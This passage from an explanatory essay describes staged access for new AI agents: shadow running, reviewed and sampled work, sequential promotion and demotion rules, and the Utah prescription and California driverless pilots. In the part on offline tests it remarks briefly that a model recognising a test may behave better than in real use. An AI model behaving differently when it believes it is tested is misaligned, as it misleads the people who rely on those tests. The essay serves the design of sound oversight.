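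This hurts newcomers most, because tests are often the only evidence they have, while an incumbent has a log of real work. The side-by-side trial described earlier gives a newcomer a fairer chance, provided that the newcomer handles live invoices and can't see that its payments don't go through. The office can also check a random sample of the newcomer's work afterwards, without marking those invoices in advance. If the newcomer makes many more errors on live invoices than on test invoices of similar difficulty, the office should disregard the test record.

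## Permissions that grow with the record

Under staged access, a newcomer starts with tasks where failures do little harm or where someone catches them in time, and the office lets it do more as results arrive. This lets the newcomer build a record of real work at little risk. A conservative bandit limits the average loss from trying a newcomer, but staged access also limits the harm a single task can do, so it suits payments, prescriptions and other work where random trials are unacceptable.

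### From old invoices to unsupervised payments

Staged access usually starts with offline tests, in which the new model processes old invoices whose correct results the office already knows. These tests are inexpensive and quickly expose an unsuitable model. But they can't show how the model will handle this month's invoices, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

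The next stage is shadow running, the side-by-side trial described earlier, in which the new model receives the same live invoices as the incumbent and the office records its outputs without using them. Because both agents handle every invoice, staff can compare them by checking fewer invoices. Suppose that in every 100 invoices, both agents are wrong on three, only the incumbent is wrong on seven, and only the newcomer is wrong on two. Staff need to examine only the nine invoices where one agent is right and the other wrong. About 200 invoices, with 18 such disputes, meet the standard of proof that earlier required 340 checked tasks from each agent. Checking only disputes misses any invoice on which both agents give the same wrong answer, so staff should also check a random sample of those where they agree. Shadow running also can't show how suppliers or staff would respond to the newcomer's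 work, because nobody acts on it.

In reviewed live work, the office uses the newcomer's outputs, but a person approves each one first. The office learns whether staff can follow the newcomer's explanations and whether suppliers dispute its payments. The results are only as reliable as the reviewers, who tend to catch fewer errors as correct results accumulate. The office can measure how many errors they catch by adding invoices with known errors to the queue. If staff catch eight of ten planted errors and find four in the newcomer's own work, the newcomer probably made about five.

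Under sampled review, the new agent acts alone and staff check a random share of its work afterwards. This can reveal a general decline but easily misses rare failures. If an agent makes ten errors in a month and staff check 10% of its work, the sample has a 35% chance of containing none of them.

In the last stage, the agent gets wider autonomy, such as handling larger payments or new suppliers. Staff still check samples of its work, but the office will hear about some failures only when a supplier complains, so its log becomes less complete as the stakes rise.

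### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing staged access with patients. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor's visit, based on photographs of the face and answers to set questions. It can choose only from pre-approved treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. In the third, physicians check a weekly sample. The pilot ends in October 2027. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), so the first patients pay to take part.

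The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes different rules, which apply to all pilots of this type. Two independent physicians must approve each early prescription. Later reviews are less frequent than in the reported Nolla plan, with weekly reviews in the second stage and a monthly audit of at least 10% of prescriptions in the third. To advance, the system must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and miss no "hard stops", the rules that block patients such as minors and pregnant women.

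If physicians found no errors, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. That is unlikely, though, because Nolla reports that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. At 96% agreement, the chance of 100 patients without a disagreement is under 2%, and physicians should expect about 20 disagreements in 500. Twenty disagreements would put the true disagreement rate between about 2.5% and 6%, though some of them would be differences of opinion rather than errors.

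The 95% requirement is also an imprecise test with only 100 cases. A system whose true agreement rate is 96% would fail 21% of the time, while one with a true rate of 90% would pass 6% of the time. Missed hard stops are more dangerous, but there is less evidence about them. If only five of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, and the system catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such cases. Testing with invented patients can provide more evidence, and the state says that outside auditors stress-test the system's safeguards.

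Utah had already started a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to review renewals before they are issued for the first 250 patients and after they are issued for the next 1,000, then to check 5% to 10% each month. The state later changed the first threshold so that each group of medicines advances after 250 prescriptions in that group, rather than all groups advancing after 250 in total. Under the old rule, a group could have advanced with only ten renewals, all error-free, a result compatible with an error rate of 26%.

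Despite the staging, Utah's medical board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot at once. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out in reply that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that reported incidents posed no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. The state's defence is reasonable for the first stage, but it won't apply once the AI sends refills directly to pharmacists.

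Patients keep their legal remedies throughout. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract with Nolla, bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service and makes clear that the state isn't endorsing the product. The contract can't waive federal law, and a law professor interviewed by ASCO AI in Oncology asks whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

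Utah also treats handing a difficult case to a person as correct behaviour, and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases. An invoice office should do the same. If it counted every hand-over as a failure, a developer could get its agent promoted faster by making it guess.

### Driverless permits in California

California grants permits for driverless vehicles in stages. On 28 April 2026 it revised its rules, allowing heavy driverless trucks for the first time (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The old rules had excluded vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more (Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for deployment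 (Fredly, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Each phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

Kalra and Paddock estimate that human drivers have 382 crashes per 100 million miles, including unreported ones. At that rate, an average driver has about an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash. A driver who crashes five times as often still has a 38% chance, so a clean phase for an ordinary vehicle is weak evidence of safety. Over 500,000 miles, the more dangerous driver's chance falls below 1 in 10,000. Trucks crash at different rates from other traffic, but requiring ten times the distance provides much stronger evidence about crashes. Even 500,000 miles provides almost no evidence about deaths, which are far rarer.

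Mileage alone can't justify a permit. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes stricter requirements for reporting, enforcement and safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck-testing permits days after the Teamsters union sued to have the new rules repealed.

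Permission can also shrink, as it did for the robotaxi company Waymo. In August 2026, California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services separately from the DMV, let Waymo expand in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Three months later, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The DMV acted because the cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

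Millions of miles on open freeways provide little evidence of how a car will handle a lane full of traffic cones, just as 80 simple invoices provide little evidence of how an agent will handle invoices with missing order numbers. The DMV's ban also covered freeways without construction work, so it was broader than the fault, but it was not a complete withdrawal.

### A promotion rule that allows for luck

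Utah and California promote at round numbers. An office can instead work out a threshold from the mistakes it is willing to risk, using the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. Suppose the manager wants to promote a newcomer that succeeds 95% of the time and reject one that succeeds 90% of the time, with a 5% chance of error in each case. After every task, she calculates how much more probable the results would be from the better agent:

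ratio = (0.95/0.90)ˢ × (0.05/0.10)ᶠ

Here *s* is the number of successes and *f* the number of failures. The ratio starts at 1. She promotes the newcomer when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise gives it another task.

Each success raises the ratio by about 5.6%, so promotion takes at least 55 tasks. A failure halves it, and the newcomer then needs about 13 more successes to make up the loss.

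| Failures so far | Promote after this many tasks | Reject if all the failures came within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | – |
| 1 | 69 | – |
| 2 | 83 | – |
| 3 | 96 | – |
| 5 | 124 | 14 tasks |
| 8 | 166 | 56 tasks |

A newcomer with a true success rate of 95% has a 6% chance of getting all of its first 55 tasks right, so most good newcomers take longer. On average, the test needs about 160 tasks for a 95% agent and 130 for a 90% one. A test with a fixed number of tasks and the same error rates would need about 300. Bad agents leave quickly, after about 20 tasks for one that succeeds 70% of the time. Agents that succeed about 93% of the time take the longest, about 230 tasks on average.

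An ordinary 95% limit doesn't allow for repeated checks. Suppose the manager calculates a lower limit for the newcomer's success rate after every invoice and promotes the agent as soon as the limit passes 90%. This happens after 29 tasks without a failure, 46 with one, 61 with two or 76 with three. If she checked only once, after a number of tasks chosen in advance, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would pass no more than 5% of the time. Checking after every task gives it more opportunities to pass by luck, so its chance of passing reaches 10% by the 76th task and keeps rising after that. Wald's thresholds are higher because they allow for repeated checks, so the 5% covers the whole trial.

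The test still assumes that tasks are independent, that reviewers judge them correctly and that the newcomer's success rate is steady. It also treats the incumbent's 90% as exact, although it is an estimate. Shadow running avoids that last problem by comparing the agents directly.

### Monitoring in place of a reputation

Close monitoring can make people willing to hire a newcomer with no track record. *Monitoring and the Cold Start Problem in Digital Platforms* (Liang, Hong and Gu, 2025) studied an online labour platform that introduced a system for tracking and reporting workers' effort. Employers could use the system on hourly projects but not on fixed-price ones. The study compared how 3,118 hourly projects changed after the system was introduced with how 9,344 fixed-price projects changed over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that altered both kinds of project equally.

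Monitoring raised the number of bids on hourly projects by 27.8%. Most of the extra bids came from workers with no reputation on the platform. Employers' preference for experienced workers weakened, and labour costs fell by an average of 19.5%. Liang and colleagues found no significant fall in completed projects or in ratings, but could have missed a small one.

Monitoring can probably do less for AI agents than this result suggests. The platform's system reassured employers that workers weren't slacking, but it couldn't show who was skilled, as the researchers point out. An invoice agent doesn't slack in that sense. The office mainly worries that it lacks ability or will do something harmful, and a log of hours worked wouldn't help with either.

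A monitor for agents would have to examine their actions. For example, it could hold any payment to a new bank account until a person approves it. The office could then accept an unknown agent, because the monitor would limit the damage the agent could do, much as the employers accepted unknown workers.

### Demotion and return

An agent that has earned wider permissions can get worse, so the rule for promotion needs a matching rule for demotion. Factories use one called a cumulative-sum chart. The office starts a score at zero, adds 13 points for each failure and subtracts one for each success, but never lets the score fall below zero. If the score reaches 55, the agent drops back one stage. These are the numbers from Wald's test in reverse.

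If the agent's success rate dropped from 95% to 90%, the chart would detect the change after about 115 checked tasks on average. It would detect a drop to 70% after about 20. If nothing had changed, the office would get a false alarm roughly once in 1,400 checked tasks. The office should act on a severe failure immediately, whatever the chart's score. Utah requires companies to report such failures within 24 hours, and the report immediately returns the system to full physician review.

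The office should usually send a demoted agent back one stage rather than dismiss it. An agent with no work can't show that its developer has fixed the fault, which is another example of the hot stove effect. Shadow running lets it keep producing evidence without putting payments at risk. Reinstating driverless cars is harder because they can't drive a freeway in shadow, so Waymo would need other evidence, such as tests on a closed course or drives with a safety driver.

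An updated agent also has to repeat some stages, but its old record can shorten them. Suppose the office's experience with this developer suggests an 80% chance that the new version still succeeds 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that it has slipped to 90%. The odds are 4 to 1 before any new results, so the new version needs 29 straight successes to reach 19 to 1, rather than 55. If the 80% is too high, the office will promote bad updates more often than it intended, so that figure should come from the developer's past updates, not its announcement.

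### When probation becomes a barrier

A long probation can lock out new models, which is the problem staged access is supposed to solve. At the office's usual pace of a dozen checks a week, an average trial of 160 reviewed tasks takes about three months. With a new flagship from Anthropic or OpenAI every 19 days, about five newer models would appear in that time. If a hundred offices each ran the trial separately, a good new model would need 16,000 reviewed tasks to pass them all.

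Fixed requirements are easier for large companies to meet. If each truck drives 550 miles a day (ten hours at 55 miles per hour), a company with ten trucks could complete both of California's test phases in six months, while a company with two would need two and a half years. Utah's change to the Doctronic pilot creates a similar burden. If the medicines fall into ten groups, the company needs 2,500 reviewed prescriptions instead of 250 to get them all through the first stage.

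The objection is strongest where errors do little harm. An office that requires 160 reviewed tasks before an agent may draft emails saves itself only a few minutes of editing. The objection is much weaker for prescriptions and truck driving, where a shorter probation would transfer the risk to patients and other drivers.

Offices can shorten probation without lowering the standard by using shadow running, which needs few checks, and by sharing results with offices that handle similar invoices. Publishing the promotion rule also helps, because developers can then estimate how long admission will take before they decide to build an agent. The office should also put the incumbent's updates through the same stages, giving them only as much credit as past updates justify. If the incumbent skips probation after every update, the rule is a barrier to newcomers, whatever its purpose.

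### Admitting a new invoice model

Suppose the office handles 100 invoices a week with its current model, which succeeds about 90% of the time, and wants to try a model from an unknown maker. The manager writes down these rules before she sees any results.

In the offline test, the new model processes 50 old invoices, plus several duplicates that the office has planted. It must get at least 40 of the 50 right and stop every duplicate. A model with a true success rate of 95% will almost always reach 40, while one with a rate of 70% will do so about 8% of the time.

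**Shadow running, 200 invoices.** For two weeks, only the incumbent's payments go out. Staff examine every dispute, meaning an invoice on which the two agents disagree, and a random 20 of the invoices on which they agree. The trial ends if the newcomer loses more disputes than it wins, or tries to pay the wrong account. In this example it wins 14 and loses four, which suggests it is about 5 percentage points more reliable than the incumbent.

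**Reviewed live work, up to 250 invoices.** The newcomer gets 25 random invoices a week, of every size and difficulty, and staff double their usual checking so that someone approves each one before payment. The manager follows Wald's test. If the test is still inconclusive after 250 invoices, the two agents probably perform about equally well, and she chooses on price. The newcomer mistypes dates on its 9th, 40th and 71st invoices. With these three failures, it earns promotion at the 96th invoice, near the end of the fourth week.

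**Sampled review.** The newcomer can now make small payments without approval. To set the limit, the manager decides that she can accept an average loss of $5 per invoice from payments to the wrong account. After *n* invoices without such an error, the rate is probably below 3/*n*. If each error loses the whole payment, the limit is

payment limit = $5 × *n*/3

The newcomer's limit is $493 because it has handled 296 live invoices. These include the 200 in shadow, where a wrong account would have shown up as a dispute unless the incumbent had made the same mistake. If the incumbent has never paid a wrong account either, its 100 checked invoices and the same 200 in shadow give it a limit of $500, only $7 more despite its longer service. A person approves any payment above an agent's limit.

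Staff go back to checking a dozen random invoices a week. After another 300 without a wrong account, which would take nearly six months, the new model's limit would double to about $1,000. A limit of $5,000 would require 3,000 checked invoices in all. Reaching that would take more than four years, and the developer will almost certainly have replaced the model by then, so large payments keep their second check indefinitely.

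The incumbent stays installed and processes a few invoices a week in shadow, so its record remains current. If the newcomer pays a wrong account even once, or its score on the cumulative-sum chart reaches 55, the incumbent takes over the unsupervised payments the same day and the newcomer returns to reviewed work.
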